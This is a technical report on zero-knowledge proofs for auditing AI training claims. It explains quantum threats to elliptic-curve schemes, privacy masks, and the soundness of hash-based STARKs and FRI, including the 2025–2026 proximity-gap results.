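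Ceremonies protect against dishonest or careless participants, but not against Shor's algorithm. Even after every copy of τ is deleted, the public point [τ] still determines it, and an attacker with a large quantum computer could recover τ by computing the discrete logarithm of [τ]. In the example, the attacker would get 7 from [7] without needing to learn the participants' secrets, 2 and 54. A string with 141,416 contributions is therefore no harder to break this way than a string with one.

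The attacker also has to recover the trapdoor only once. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) calls this an on-setup attack, in which one quantum computation on fixed public parameters lets an ordinary computer produce every later forgery. That computation finds a single discrete logarithm, which gives universal forgery, the ability to prove any statement that the reference string supports. Breaking digital signatures is slower because each key requires its own discrete logarithm.

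The recovered τ is a number of about 32 bytes, which its owner can copy, sell or leak. Babbush and colleagues describe it as a tradable exploit. Trainers that have never had access to a quantum computer could therefore forge proofs. Forging would also take much less computation than honest proving, since the forger can skip both the training and the work of proving it.

Many projects reuse the same reference string, so an attacker who computed one discrete logarithm could forge proofs for all of them. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists more than a dozen projects that started from the same contribution to a shared ceremony, Perpetual Powers of Tau. Those projects share this weakness unless they added further secrets to τ.

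Victims might not notice a forged proof. Babbush and colleagues give the example of Tornado Cash, a service that mixes deposits to hide who owns them. A forger could withdraw money from it unnoticed until the balance reached zero. A false claim about training compute drains no balance, so an auditor would need outside evidence, such as power records, to suspect anything.

A new ceremony on the same curve would help only until the attacker computed another logarithm. Moving from BN254 to BLS12-381 wouldn't gain much time either, since Babbush and colleagues expect that the first quantum computers able to break 256-bit curves will also be able to break BLS12-381, or will need only slightly more capacity to do so.

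### Schemes without a trapdoor

Some elliptic-curve systems need no secret setup. Many of them build on the Pedersen commitment, which uses two public points, G and [k]. To commit to a number m, the trainer picks a random r and publishes [m + rk]. Designers usually derive [k] from a hash of some public text so that nobody knows k, but k still exists and Shor's algorithm can find it.

Suppose k is 5 and a trainer commits to a compute total of 15 with r = 3. The commitment is [15 + 3·5] = [30]. If the trainer learns k, it can open the same commitment to a total of 5 with r = 5, because 5 + 5·5 is also 30. As with KZG, the trainer has to compute only one discrete logarithm, and can then use k on every commitment made with the same two points.

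Several proof systems extend this idea to long lists of numbers by using many public points. Bulletproofs and Halo 2 shrink an opening by repeatedly folding the list in half. For a billion entries (2³⁰), an opening takes about 60 points, or 2 kilobytes, but the auditor's work grows in proportion to the list's length. Hyrax arranges the numbers in a square table and commits to each row separately. All three avoid the risk of a dishonest ceremony, but a trainer that can compute discrete logarithms can still change the numbers without changing the commitment, because it only needs to know how two of the public points are related.

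The sources differ on how reusable such an attack would be. Babbush and colleagues count Pedersen commitments and Bulletproofs among the targets of on-setup attacks, but they also say that Zcash became immune to these attacks when it moved to Halo 2, even though its proofs would still lose their soundness. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* reports a different conclusion by Zcash's developers, that one logarithm on either of the two curves Zcash's Halo 2 proofs use would be enough to attack the coins that depend on those proofs. The developers' view seems more convincing because Halo 2 also commits with fixed public points. It has no trapdoor, so users don't have to trust a ceremony, but a quantum attacker probably wouldn't have to repeat any work.

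Replacing the proof system may not be enough. Hopwood and Grigg (2025), in *Quantum Recoverability*, point out that Zcash also records its coins in elliptic-curve commitments, which are separate from the proof system. Even if Zcash switched to quantum-resistant proofs, an attacker could open those old commitments to coins that never existed. The new proofs would be sound, but the commitments they refer to would no longer be bound to a single value. A trainer that had used elliptic-curve commitments for its data and weights would have the same problem.

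Hopwood and Grigg propose to derive the random number in each new commitment from a hash of everything that the commitment contains. A future proof system could then also check this hash, which an attacker could not match to different contents. Zcash now uses this format for its newest coins. A trainer could get similar protection more simply by publishing a hash of its data and weights, mixed with a random number, next to the elliptic-curve commitment. It would have to do so before anyone can compute discrete logarithms, because after that a dishonest trainer could choose which data set to claim it had used and publish the hash of that one.

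## What a quantum computer breaks: soundness, and rarely secrecy

Auditors are right to worry that a quantum computer will one day produce convincing proofs of false claims in any elliptic-curve system. Trainers mostly have less reason to worry that one will extract their weights or data from a stored copy of a proof they publish today, because a well-made proof contains no information about the witness.

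### Grades of zero knowledge

Cryptographers distinguish three grades of zero knowledge, according to how well the simulator, which never sees the witness, can imitate real proofs:

- Perfect: simulated and real proofs have exactly the same probability distribution, so no amount of computing can tell them apart.
- Statistical: the distributions differ by a negligible amount, and even an attacker with unlimited computing power gains almost nothing.
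- Computational: the distributions may differ a lot, but telling them apart would take an impractical amount of computation. A new kind of computer could end this protection.

Groth's *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments* proves that Groth16 is perfectly zero-knowledge, even when the attacker has the trapdoor as well as the proof. Sefranek's *How (Not) to Simulate PLONK* proves statistical zero knowledge for the current version of PLONK with KZG commitments. The simulator fails with probability at most (5n + 2)/p, where n is the number of gates (single additions or multiplications) and p is the size of the field. For a billion gates on a common curve, this bound is below 2⁻²²⁰.

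### Hiding and binding

A commitment is hiding if it reveals nothing about its contents, and binding if the trainer cannot open it to different contents. No commitment can have both properties against unlimited computing power. A perfectly hiding commitment must have a valid opening for every possible content, so a trainer with enough computing power could find an opening to different contents. If only one content has a valid opening, as perfect binding requires, an attacker with enough computing power could find that content by trying every possibility.

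The Pedersen commitment [m + rk] hides m perfectly. Take the earlier commitment [30], with k = 5 and arithmetic modulo 101. A quantum attacker can learn that m + 5r = 30, but the compute total m could be 15 with r = 3, 10 with r = 4, or 5 with r = 5. Each of the 101 possible totals has exactly one matching r, and the trainer chose r at random, so the attacker learns nothing about m. A trainer that knows k can use these same pairs to change its claim.

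If the trainer also publishes [r], the commitment consists of [3] and [30]. Only m = 15 fits both values, so even a quantum computer can't help the trainer cheat. But an attacker with a quantum computer can compute 3 from [3] and subtract 3 × 5 from 30 to get the total, m = 15. ElGamal encryption, a classic elliptic-curve method, has the same form.

Succinct proofs can't use perfectly binding commitments, because their commitments are much shorter than the data they commit to. Binding therefore depends on a computational assumption, but the commitments can still hide the data perfectly.

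### Why recorded proofs stay private

In Groth16, the point [A] conceals the number α + a + rδ, where a depends on the witness and r is a fresh random mask. Working modulo 101 with α = 3 and δ = 5, an attacker who learns that A = 7 still can't work out a, because a is 14 if r = 99, 20 if r = 17, and every other value of a has one matching r. The point [B] has its own mask. Once A and B are fixed, the verification equation leaves only one possible C for the given statement. All witnesses for a statement therefore produce the same proofs with the same probabilities.

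A quantum computer could recover A, B, C and every secret in the setup, but none of these numbers depends on which witness the trainer used. Storing a proof until such a computer exists therefore wouldn't help an attacker identify the witness.

Soundness has no such protection. A false statement also has a C that satisfies the equation. Only the difficulty of computing that C protects the auditor, and Shor's algorithm removes that difficulty.

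KZG proofs need masks too, since a plain commitment [p(τ)] contains no randomness. PLONK masks each secret polynomial by adding a random multiple of Z, the polynomial that is zero at every constraint point. This leaves the values at the constraint points unchanged and randomises the values elsewhere. Sefranek shows that each random coefficient can mask one revealed value. A proof reveals two values of the polynomial A, one at τ through the commitment and one at the random point where the auditor tests it, so PLONK adds (ρ₁X + ρ₂)·Z(X) to A, with random ρ₁ and ρ₂.

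The original specification of PLONK lacked some of these masks. It split one large polynomial into three pieces and committed to each without adding randomness. Sefranek found the flaw while trying to build a simulator, and showed an attack on a circuit with a single multiplication. One of the three commitments leaked the product of two masks. An attacker who can compute discrete logarithms and has two candidate witnesses can calculate the masks each candidate implies and compare their product with the leaked one, which almost always identifies the right witness. PLONK's designers corrected the specification in June 2022. Sefranek left open whether an ordinary computer could exploit the older version.

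Proofs made under the old specification could therefore leak some information to someone with a future quantum computer. The leak would be small, since a proof of less than 500 bytes can't contain a billion weights. But a rival with a stolen model might be able to confirm that the proof was about that model.

Software can also omit masks that the specification requires. *Bad Protocol Design/Impl* lists a high-severity bug in which the PLONK code of Dusk Network, a blockchain project, left out some of them. Such a bug can expose the witness without affecting soundness, so an auditor who tests only whether the system rejects false claims would miss it.

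### How one simulator provides privacy and forgeries

The procedure for forging a Groth16 proof is also the simulator used to show that Groth16 proofs keep the witness private. It doesn't use the witness or depend on the statement being true, so its output can't reveal the witness, and it can forge a proof of a false statement as easily as a true one. Privacy only requires that the simulator exist, but forging a proof requires running it with the trapdoor.

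Fuchsbauer, in *Subversion-zero-knowledge SNARKs*, describes the trapdoor as a backdoor that the parameters of these systems always contain. Designers can't remove it without losing the simulator, which the usual argument for privacy depends on.

In the security analysis, the simulator for a hash-based proof can choose the random oracle's outputs, so it can pick a challenge first and then write messages that fit it. It doesn't need a secret number. A real attacker, even one with a quantum computer, has to use a fixed hash function whose outputs they can't choose. A hash-based proof can therefore be zero-knowledge without containing a trapdoor that Shor's algorithm could recover.

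### Unmasked commitments and encrypted attachments

A trainer may publish a commitment to its weights separately from the proof, and the masks inside the proof don't protect that commitment. If it is a plain KZG commitment, anyone with a candidate set of weights can use an ordinary computer to recompute the commitment and check whether it matches.

A quantum attacker can also recover p(τ), which gives one equation involving all the weights. Suppose the weights are the coefficients of X² + wX + 5, and the attacker knows all of them except w. If τ = 7 and the commitment is [75], the attacker recovers 75 and solves 49 + 7w + 5 = 75 to get w = 3. A 255-bit number can determine about fifteen unknown 16-bit weights, but not billions. The danger is greatest for a model that differs only slightly from a public one. The trainer can avoid it by adding one random coefficient for the commitment and another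 for each value it will later open.

Encrypted data sent alongside a proof can leak far more. An auditor might ask for a sample of the training data, which the trainer encrypts with the auditor's elliptic-curve key. An attacker who stores the message can decrypt it once a large quantum computer exists, as in the example with [3] and [30]. *Post-Quantum Threats to Ethereum Privacy* emphasises that this damage is irreversible, because no upgrade can re-encrypt copies that attackers already have.

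A trainer that hires another company to make its proofs takes a bigger risk. RISC Zero's *Cryptographic Security Model*, which covers its zkVM (a system that proves the execution of ordinary programs), warns that whoever generates a proof can see the secret data. The trainer would have to send its weights and data to the hired company, and an eavesdropper could record the whole transfer.

Quantum-resistant encryption largely solves both problems. ML-KEM, a standard lattice-based method for agreeing on an encryption key, requires a 1,088-byte message in its middle-sized version. That is about 33 times the size of a compressed curve point but negligible next to a data set. According to a16z crypto's *Quantum computing and blockchains*, Chrome and Cloudflare already combine ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve method, so an attacker would have to break both.

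### Malicious parameters

The usual definition of zero knowledge assumes that whoever generated the reference string followed the rules. Fuchsbauer reports that researchers found an attack on a system for selling digital information, such as the solution to a Sudoku puzzle. The buyer generated the reference string so that the seller couldn't forge a proof. But a dishonest buyer could choose a string that made the seller's proof reveal something about the solution before the buyer paid. An auditor that generated the reference string for its own audit could try the same attack on a trainer.

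In Groth16, for example, a malicious auditor could publish [0] instead of [δ]. The mask rδ would then always be zero, and the point [A] would contain α + a with nothing to hide a.

A system has subversion zero knowledge if it stays private even when an attacker chooses the reference string. Fuchsbauer shows that Groth16 has this property without modification if the prover first uses pairings to check that the string has the right structure. The software behind the Sudoku sale used an older system, which needs four extra points in its parameters to make this check possible. A trainer should run the check before publishing its first proof.

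The result assumes that nobody can produce points such as [1], [τ] and [τ²] without knowing τ. Fuchsbauer also proves a weaker property, witness indistinguishability, without any assumption. Under any parameters that pass the check, proofs made from different witnesses have the same distribution, so even a quantum computer can't tell them apart. This doesn't help when only one witness exists, as with a Sudoku that has one solution. But if a trainer uses perfectly hiding commitments for its data and weights, every possible data set fits the public statement, and the proof reveals nothing about which one the trainer used.

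### Hash-based proofs that reveal their witness

A STARK can be sound without being private. The prover opens random entries in a table calculated from the witness, and unless it masks them, those entries reveal information about the data or weights. A proof of 200 kilobytes is too small to contain a large model, but it can expose thousands of values, and a long training run may need many proofs.

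The Merkle paths can leak as well, because each path includes the hash of a neighbouring entry that the prover didn't open. SP1, a zkVM made by Succinct, works with 31-bit numbers. If each entry held a single such number, an attacker could hash all roughly 2 billion possibilities on an ordinary computer and find the neighbour. Entries often hold many numbers, which makes guessing harder but doesn't guarantee secrecy. A prover can prevent both leaks by masking its polynomials, much as PLONK does, and by adding a long random number (a salt) to each entry before hashing it.

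Many systems skip these steps. According to a16z crypto's *Putting the zk in zkVM*, most zkVMs are not zero-knowledge unless the user wraps the proof in one that is. Succinct's *Security Model* states that SP1's individual STARK proofs are not zero-knowledge, while its Groth16 and PLONK wrappers are. A trainer could publish only the wrapped proof and keep the STARK secret. This protects the weights, but leaves the auditor with a proof that a quantum computer could forge. Releasing the STARK later would solve that problem, but the STARK could leak private information.

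RISC Zero aims for perfect zero knowledge but hasn't written a mathematical proof that its system achieves it. It advises caution to anyone with critical privacy needs. Its first-stage proofs leak the length of the computation, which could reveal the size of a training run. A second stage combines these proofs into one and removes this leak.

Jolt, a zkVM developed by a16z crypto, gained zero knowledge in early 2026. Its earlier proofs contained unmasked messages that leaked information about the witness. The new version replaces those messages with hiding commitments and proves that the hidden values would have passed the checks. This adds about 3 kilobytes to a proof and almost no proving time. But Jolt uses elliptic-curve commitments, so a quantum computer would break the soundness of its proofs, though not their privacy.

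In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a design for training with RISC Zero as its reference zkVM. The trainer publishes Merkle roots of the data, the weights and many intermediate values, along with a hash of the model's specification. Individual entries stay private inside the proof, so their neighbours don't leak, but outsiders could still test guesses against an unsalted hash. An entire data set in the right order would be difficult to guess, but an architecture could be much easier, since a rival might need to try only a few million plausible combinations of layers and widths.

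The specification in this design also includes the run's random seed, which acts as a salt if it is long and secret. But a trainer might publish the seed to show that its starting weights had no earlier training, and would then need a separate salt to keep its architecture private.

### What is at risk in each family

| System | Secrecy of recorded proofs | Soundness against a large quantum computer |
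|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | Perfect, if the parameters pass the check | Lost |
| PLONK with KZG | Statistical, if the software applies every mask | Lost |
| STARK with masks and salts | Kept while the hash function is secure | Kept, with large enough security margins |
| STARK without masks or salts | Not guaranteed, even against ordinary computers | Kept, with large enough security margins |

In a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack, someone records encrypted data today to decrypt it with a future quantum computer. a16z crypto argues that this threat doesn't apply to zero-knowledge SNARKs, even those built on elliptic curves, because they contain no secret to decrypt. This is correct for Groth16 and the corrected PLONK, but the older PLONK shows that the argument depends on the masks. The threat does apply to any data that the trainer encrypts with elliptic curves and sends alongside a proof.

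*Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* discusses two names for the danger to proofs. The cryptologist Andreas Renz calls it "collect now, forge later". Marin Ivezic, who wrote the article, prefers "trust now, forge later", because the information a forger needs is usually public already and nobody has to collect it secretly. Ivezic's name seems more accurate. The danger lasts as long as auditors accept new proofs from a vulnerable system, regardless of how long the weights must stay secret. Proofs made before the first large quantum computer remain good evidence only if someone can establish when the trainer made them.

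## How hash-based STARKs work and how large they are

In a STARK, the trainer uses Merkle trees to commit to tables of polynomial values. The auditor opens some of the entries, and the hash paths for those entries make up most of the proof.

### From a computation to a table

The trainer first records an execution trace, with one row for each step of the computation and one column for each value the program tracks. In a zkVM, a row is roughly one processor instruction, and there are often hundreds of columns. For example, a toy program with a single column might start with w = 10 and replace w with 3w(w + 1), modulo 17, at each step. After three steps, the rows are 10, 7, 15 and 6.

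Next, the trainer turns the column into a polynomial. It assigns the rows to the powers of 4, which modulo 17 are 1, 4, 16 and 13 before they repeat, and finds the polynomial of degree at most 3 that takes the right values there:

p(X) = 1 + 2X + 3X² + 4X³

This gives p(1) = 10, p(4) = 7, p(16) = 15 and p(13) = 6. Moving down a row means multiplying X by 4, so the program's rule becomes one equation, p(4X) = 3p(X)(p(X) + 1), which must hold at X = 1, 4 and 16.

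The trainer then evaluates p on a larger set of points, here all 16 non-zero numbers modulo 17. The resulting table is a codeword of a Reed–Solomon code, the set of all tables that polynomials below a given degree can produce. The code's rate ρ is the number of coefficients divided by the length of the table, here 4/16 = 1/4. Its inverse, 4, is the blowup factor. (*FASTAR* (2026), a paper on speeding up these proofs, uses ρ for the blowup factor instead.) Two different cubics agree at at most 3 points, so any two codewords differ in at least 13 of their 16 entries.

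Finally, the trainer builds a Merkle tree over the table and publishes the root. Real systems use a larger set of points that excludes the trace's own, because opening a trace point would reveal a raw value from the training run.

### Checking the program's rule

The rule holds at 1, 4 and 16 exactly when (X − 1)(X − 4)(X − 16) divides p(4X) − 3p(X)(p(X) + 1). The quotient here is H(X) = 3X³ + 8X² + 11X + 3, and the trainer also commits to a table of its values. To test the division at X = 2, the auditor asks for p(2), p(8) and H(2), which are 15, 13 and 13. Modulo 17, the dividend is 13 − 3·15·16 = 7 and the divisor is (2 − 1)(2 − 4)(2 − 16) = 11. Multiplying the divisor by H(2) gives 11·13 = 7, which matches the dividend.

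Suppose the trainer claims that the last row is 5 instead of 6. The rule then fails at X = 16, and for any cubic H the trainer chooses, the identity holds at no more than 6 of the 16 points. The trainer could instead fill H's table with numbers that satisfy the identity at the points the auditor might open, but those numbers would not come from a cubic. The auditor therefore also needs evidence that each table is close to a codeword.

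*RISC Zero zkVM* (Bruestle and Gafni, 2023) describes a STARK that uses a refinement called DEEP-ALI. The auditor picks a random point z outside the table, usually from a much larger field, and the trainer states the values of the polynomials there. The auditor then checks the identity once, at z. To show that p(z) is correct, the trainer uses the quotient (p(X) − p(z))/(X − z), as in KZG. A random combination merges all such quotients into one table, so one closeness test covers the entire proof.

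### Folding with FRI

Ben-Sasson, Bentov, Horesh and Riabzev published that test, FRI, in 2018. It shrinks the polynomial by half in each round until only a constant remains:

1. The trainer separates the even and odd powers of X. With Y = X², p(X) = (1 + 3Y) + X·(2 + 4Y).
2. The auditor sends a random challenge, say 5. The trainer adds 5 times the odd part to the even part, which gives (1 + 3Y) + 5(2 + 4Y) = 11 + 23Y, or 11 + 6Y modulo 17.
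3. The trainer evaluates 11 + 6Y at the squares of the original points and commits to the results. Since x and −x have the same square, the new table has 8 entries instead of 16.
4. The next challenge, say 3, turns 11 + 6Y into the constant 11 + 18 = 12. The trainer sends it openly.

The auditor checks the folding at random positions. At X = 2, the trainer opens p(2) = 15 and p(−2) = 11. Half their sum is 13, which is the even part at Y = 4. Their difference divided by 2·2 is 1, which is the odd part. The folded value must therefore be 13 + 5·1 = 18 = 1 modulo 17. The auditor compares this with the entry at Y = 4 in the second table, which is 11 + 6·4 = 35 = 1. The auditor then asks for the entry at Y = −4, which is 4, and folds the two entries in the same way to get 12.

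Following one position through every round is called a query. Suppose a trainer's first table is far from every codeword. If the trainer folds it honestly, the last table will almost certainly disagree with any constant at many positions. If the trainer substitutes a better table partway through, many positions will fail the folding check. In a non-interactive proof, both the challenges and the positions come from hashes.

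### How much security each query adds

If a table differs from its nearest codeword in a fraction δ of its entries, one query misses the errors with probability about 1 − δ, and s queries all miss them with probability about (1 − δ)ˢ. Any k entries of a table lie on a polynomial with k coefficients, so every table agrees with some codeword in at least a fraction ρ of its entries. This means δ cannot exceed 1 − ρ, a limit called capacity. Each query therefore adds at most log₂(1/ρ) bits of security, or 3 bits for a blowup factor of 8.

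This calculation assumes that folding doesn't bring a bad table closer to the code. Each round starts with two half-length tables, u for the even part and v for the odd part, and the challenge ζ selects the combination u + ζv. A code has a proximity gap at distance δ if either every such combination is within δ of a codeword or only a tiny share of them are. Ben-Sasson, Carmon, Ishai, Kopparty and Saraf proved such a gap for distances up to the Johnson radius, 1 − √ρ, and conjectured it for distances all the way up to capacity. The proven result gives half as many bits per query as the conjecture:

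| Blowup factor | Proven bits per query | Conjectured bits per query | Queries for 100 bits, proven | Queries for 100 bits, conjectured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200 | 100 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 100 | 50 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 3 | 67 | 34 |
| 16 | 2 | 4 | 50 | 25 |

Suppose a system uses a blowup factor of 2, 84 queries and 16 bits of grinding. Grinding requires the trainer to search for a number whose hash starts with 16 zero bits, which multiplies the work of each forgery attempt by about 2¹⁶. If the conjecture holds, the system has 84 + 16 = 100 bits of security. Without the conjecture, only 42 + 16 = 58 bits are proven, and an ordinary data centre could carry out 2⁵⁸ steps. Nobody knows how to forge a proof in so few steps, since the best known general attacks pass each query with a probability only slightly above ρ. But an auditor who accepts such a proof relies on the conjecture as well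 as on the hash function.

### A worked proof size

Consider a trace with about a million rows (2²⁰) and 100 columns, in which each value takes 4 bytes. With a blowup factor of 8, the tables have 2²³ entries and each hash takes 32 bytes. To save space, the trainer folds by a factor of 8 in each round and stops after five rounds, when the polynomial has only 32 coefficients. It stores the 8 values that fold together in one leaf of the tree, so a single path covers all of them. The challenges come from a larger field, so the folded values take 16 bytes each. One query then requires the following data:

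| Opened for one query | Bytes |
|---|---|
| One row of the trace, 100 values | 400 |
| Its Merkle path, 23 hashes | 736 |
| The matching row for H, 8 values | 32 |
| Its Merkle path, 23 hashes | 736 |
| Values in five FRI rounds, 7 new ones per round | 560 |
| Merkle paths in those rounds, 20 + 17 + 14 + 11 + 8 = 70 hashes | 2,240 |
| Total | 4,704 |

Hashes make up almost four fifths of the total. The proof takes about 160 kilobytes with 34 queries and about 315 kilobytes with the 67 queries that the proven bound requires. The trainer can make both proofs somewhat smaller, because paths from different queries overlap near the root. The smaller figure is within the typical range for STARKs given earlier, and Ethereum IPTF puts newer hash-based systems such as Plonky3 and Binius at 70 to 250 kilobytes.

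A longer computation adds little to the proof, because doubling the trace lengthens each path by one hash. With a trace 16 times as long, a query takes about 6,000 bytes, and 34 queries take 204 kilobytes instead of 160. Raising the blowup factor to 16 would shrink the proof from 160 kilobytes to about 123, but the trainer would have to compute and hash twice as many entries. Using longer hash outputs as a precaution against quantum computers would lengthen every path proportionally.

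### What STIR and WHIR save

FRI uses the same number of queries in every round because the polynomial and the table shrink by the same factor, which keeps the rate constant. STIR, which Arnon, Chiesa, Fenzi and Yogev published in 2024, lowers the rate each round. In the worked case, the trainer still folds the polynomial by a factor of 8 but evaluates the result on a table half as long as the previous one, instead of an eighth as long, so the rate falls from 1/8 to 1/32, 1/128 and so on. Each query provides more security at a lower rate, so the proven bound requires 67 queries in the first round, then 40, 29, 23 and 19.

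FRI would open 335 groups of values over those five rounds, while STIR opens 178. STIR's later tables are longer and so have longer paths, but the low-degree test still shrinks from about 188 to 128 kilobytes. STIR doesn't affect the openings of the trace and H, so the whole proof shrinks by the same 60 kilobytes, from about 315 to 255.

WHIR, by the same four researchers, also lowers the rate in each round and is designed mainly for fast checking. It can test both that a table is close to a codeword and that the underlying polynomial satisfies another equation, such as having a certain value at a certain point. WHIR can therefore work directly as a polynomial commitment, including for the polynomials in many variables that several newer proof systems use.

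### The conjectures that failed

In November 2025, several groups showed that the strongest conjectures were false. According to *When Lists Go Super Saiyan*, Diamond and Gruen were the first. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) then refuted three conjectures that designers had used for FRI, its variant DEEP-FRI, STIR and WHIR. Two concerned folding, and the third concerned list decoding, which means finding all the codewords near a given table. Long lists are a problem because a trainer whose table is near many codewords hasn't committed to one polynomial.

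A count shows why such lists become enormous near capacity. Take a table with n random entries from a field of size q, and polynomials with k coefficients. For any set of a positions, the chance that some polynomial matches the table at all of them is about 1/qᵃ⁻ᵏ. There are C(n, a) ways to choose the positions, so we expect about C(n, a)/qᵃ⁻ᵏ polynomials to match the table at a positions. At rate 1/2, C(n, a) is close to 2ⁿ when a is near n/2. If q is 2¹²⁸, the expected number stays huge until a exceeds k by about n/128.

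By this count, a table can agree with very many codewords in about 50.8% of its entries, not just 50%. Each query then adds at most 0.98 bits instead of 1, so 100 queries lose about 2 bits. Crites and Stewart proposed weaker conjectures with a limit of this kind. The Zero Knowledge Podcast described the effect on conjectured security as slight. In *Proximity Gaps*, a post for zkSecurity, Mohnblatt (2025) concluded that designers should assume a smaller δ and adjust the number of queries to match.

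Later counterexamples extended the unsafe region. *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) gives a counterexample over prime fields for the evenly structured sets of points that practical systems use. It lies below capacity by a distance proportional to 1/log n, which shrinks very slowly as tables grow. The counterexample may therefore affect a wider range of δ than the count above, depending on a constant.

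### From conjectured to proven bits

The refutations did little direct damage, but they made designers less willing to rely on the unrefuted parts of the conjectures. Developers used to estimate the security of FRI by multiplying the number of queries by the logarithm of the blowup factor. According to Plonky3's documentation, this estimate is no longer valid in general, and developers should use a proven bound for their exact version of FRI.

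The Ethereum Foundation, which funds research for the Ethereum blockchain, has pushed hardest for this change. In July 2025, it asked zkVM teams to aim for 128 bits of security and proofs under 300 KiB (about 307 kilobytes), without a final layer that needs a trusted setup, though it accepted 100 bits for the first months of use (Ethereum Foundation, 2025). In December, it specified that the security level had to be provable and set deadlines of the end of May 2026 for 100 bits and 600 KiB, and the end of 2026 for 128 bits and 300 KiB. Teams calculate their security with a shared tool, soundcalc, which applies the latest bounds. The December requirements also include a written security argument for each system's overall design, according to *zkEVM Security Sprint* (Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis, 2026).

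The July announcement had already allowed the 100-bit milestone that CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed* called a quiet retreat. The switch to provable bits was the more demanding change. In the worked example, 128 proven bits would require 86 queries and more than 400 kilobytes. Raising the blowup factor to 32 would shrink the proof to roughly 270 kilobytes, within the December limit, but would make the tables four times as long. CryptoSlate reports that the Foundation sees WHIR as one way to meet the target.

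These figures cover only the queries. The auditor also has to allow for the chance that a folding challenge brings a bad table closer to the code. Making that chance small enough may require a larger field and slightly larger values.

Some researchers are also checking the security proofs by computer. According to *Isabelle/STARK* (2026), the simple-rbr-fri project includes a soundness proof for FRI in the proof language Lean, though the version the paper cites lacked one supporting lemma.

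### The advances of 2026

The Ethereum Foundation has also offered a $1 million Proximity Prize for settling the remaining questions. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) sets out the prize's main challenges, which are to determine how far from the code a table can be before the guarantees fail. In August 2026, the Foundation opened better.codes, where anyone can have AI agents work on one such problem and a computer checks every proof. The Foundation acknowledges in its announcement, *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026), that deployed systems have their full 128 bits of security only if the conjectures hold.

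In one early entry, a user named nasqret considered a code of length 2¹⁸ and rate 1/2 and bounded the number of codewords within 76,790 errors of any table, about 10 errors past the Johnson radius. The method inspired a much larger advance within weeks. *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes up to Capacity* (Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm, developed with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, that finds all nearby codewords at any fixed distance below capacity, over prime fields. The Johnson radius had been the limit for such algorithms since the 1990s.

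The older algorithm, by Guruswami and Sudan, builds an auxiliary polynomial Q(X, Y) that vanishes with multiplicity m at every entry of the table. Q must satisfy about nm²/2 conditions, and it can have only about m²A²/(2k) coefficients if every polynomial that matches the table in A places is to be a factor. There are enough coefficients only when A exceeds √(nk). This is a fraction √ρ of the table, which corresponds to the Johnson radius. Brakensiek and colleagues added variables to Q for the derivatives of the unknown polynomial. The algorithm isn't given these derivatives, but a Taylor expansion relates them to the value in the table, which removes enough conditions to bring A down to just above k.

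*Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Jeronimo, 2026) soon extended the method to proximity gaps, again with crucial help from an AI model. *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025) had already proved similar gaps for codes with randomly chosen points. Jeronimo's theorem covers every set of points, including the structured ones that practical systems use for speed. *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity* (Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi, 2026) gives simpler proofs of both advances.

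These theorems are consistent with the counterexamples. They apply at a fixed distance below capacity once the table is long enough, whereas Krachun and colleagues' counterexample gets closer to capacity as the table grows.

The theorems also don't yet reduce the number of queries in practice. Jeronimo shows that at most nᶜ folding challenges are bad, so a random one is bad with probability at most nᶜ/q, but gives no usable value for the exponent c. For the worked example's table of 2²³ entries, an exponent of 10 would require a field of about 2³³⁰ elements to reach 100 bits of security, but the fields in use have around 2¹²⁴. The theorem requires the field's characteristic, the prime it is built on, to exceed the degree of the polynomial. The 31-bit primes in many zkVMs satisfy this for a trace of a million rows, but the binary fields in Binius do not.

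The bounds can improve only up to a limit. *Combinatorial limitations of list-decoding Reed-Solomon codes* (2026) gives codes in which a table of length n agrees with at least n codewords in about 1.5 times as many entries as the rate guarantees. However, these codes use every field element as a point, while practical codes use only a small share of them.

Until someone finds practical constants, a trainer that wants a proof about its training run whose soundness doesn't depend on conjectures should set the number of queries by the Johnson radius. This adds about 155 kilobytes in the worked case, a small increase for a claim that auditors may want to rely on for years.

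## Security of the hash step against classical and quantum attackers

Calling a STARK "post-quantum" means that nobody knows an efficient quantum attack on it, and that researchers have proved this type of system sound against quantum attackers in an idealised model. Shor's algorithm exploits a repeating pattern in elliptic-curve groups, but hash functions have no known pattern of this kind, so a quantum attacker has only general search methods such as Grover's algorithm. The soundness proof also covers unknown attacks, but it treats the hash as an ideal function, which no real hash matches exactly.

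### Random oracles with quantum queries

The random oracle model replaces the hash function with an imaginary table that assigns an independent random output to every possible input. Anyone can look up an entry, and there is no other way to learn anything about an output. An attacker's power then depends only on t, the number of lookups it makes, so the security proof doesn't have to assume that any mathematical problem is hard.

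The code of a hash function such as SHA-256 is public, so a real attacker with a quantum computer can evaluate the function on a superposition, a combination of many inputs at once. Reading the result gives only one output, but an algorithm can first make the useful outputs more likely. The quantum random oracle model includes this ability by allowing lookups in superposition. A soundness proof in the ordinary random oracle model does not cover such an attacker, so researchers had to find new proofs.

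### Why a quantum prover is hard to rewind

The usual soundness argument for an interactive proof treats the cheating trainer as a program that the analyst can rewind. The analyst runs the program until it publishes a Merkle root, saves its state, sends a challenge and records the entries the program opens. The analyst then restores that state and repeats this with a different challenge. After enough runs, the recorded entries either make up most of the committed table or include two different values for the same entry, which would reveal a hash collision.

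This can take many runs. With 67 openings per run, a table of 8 million entries needs more than 100,000.

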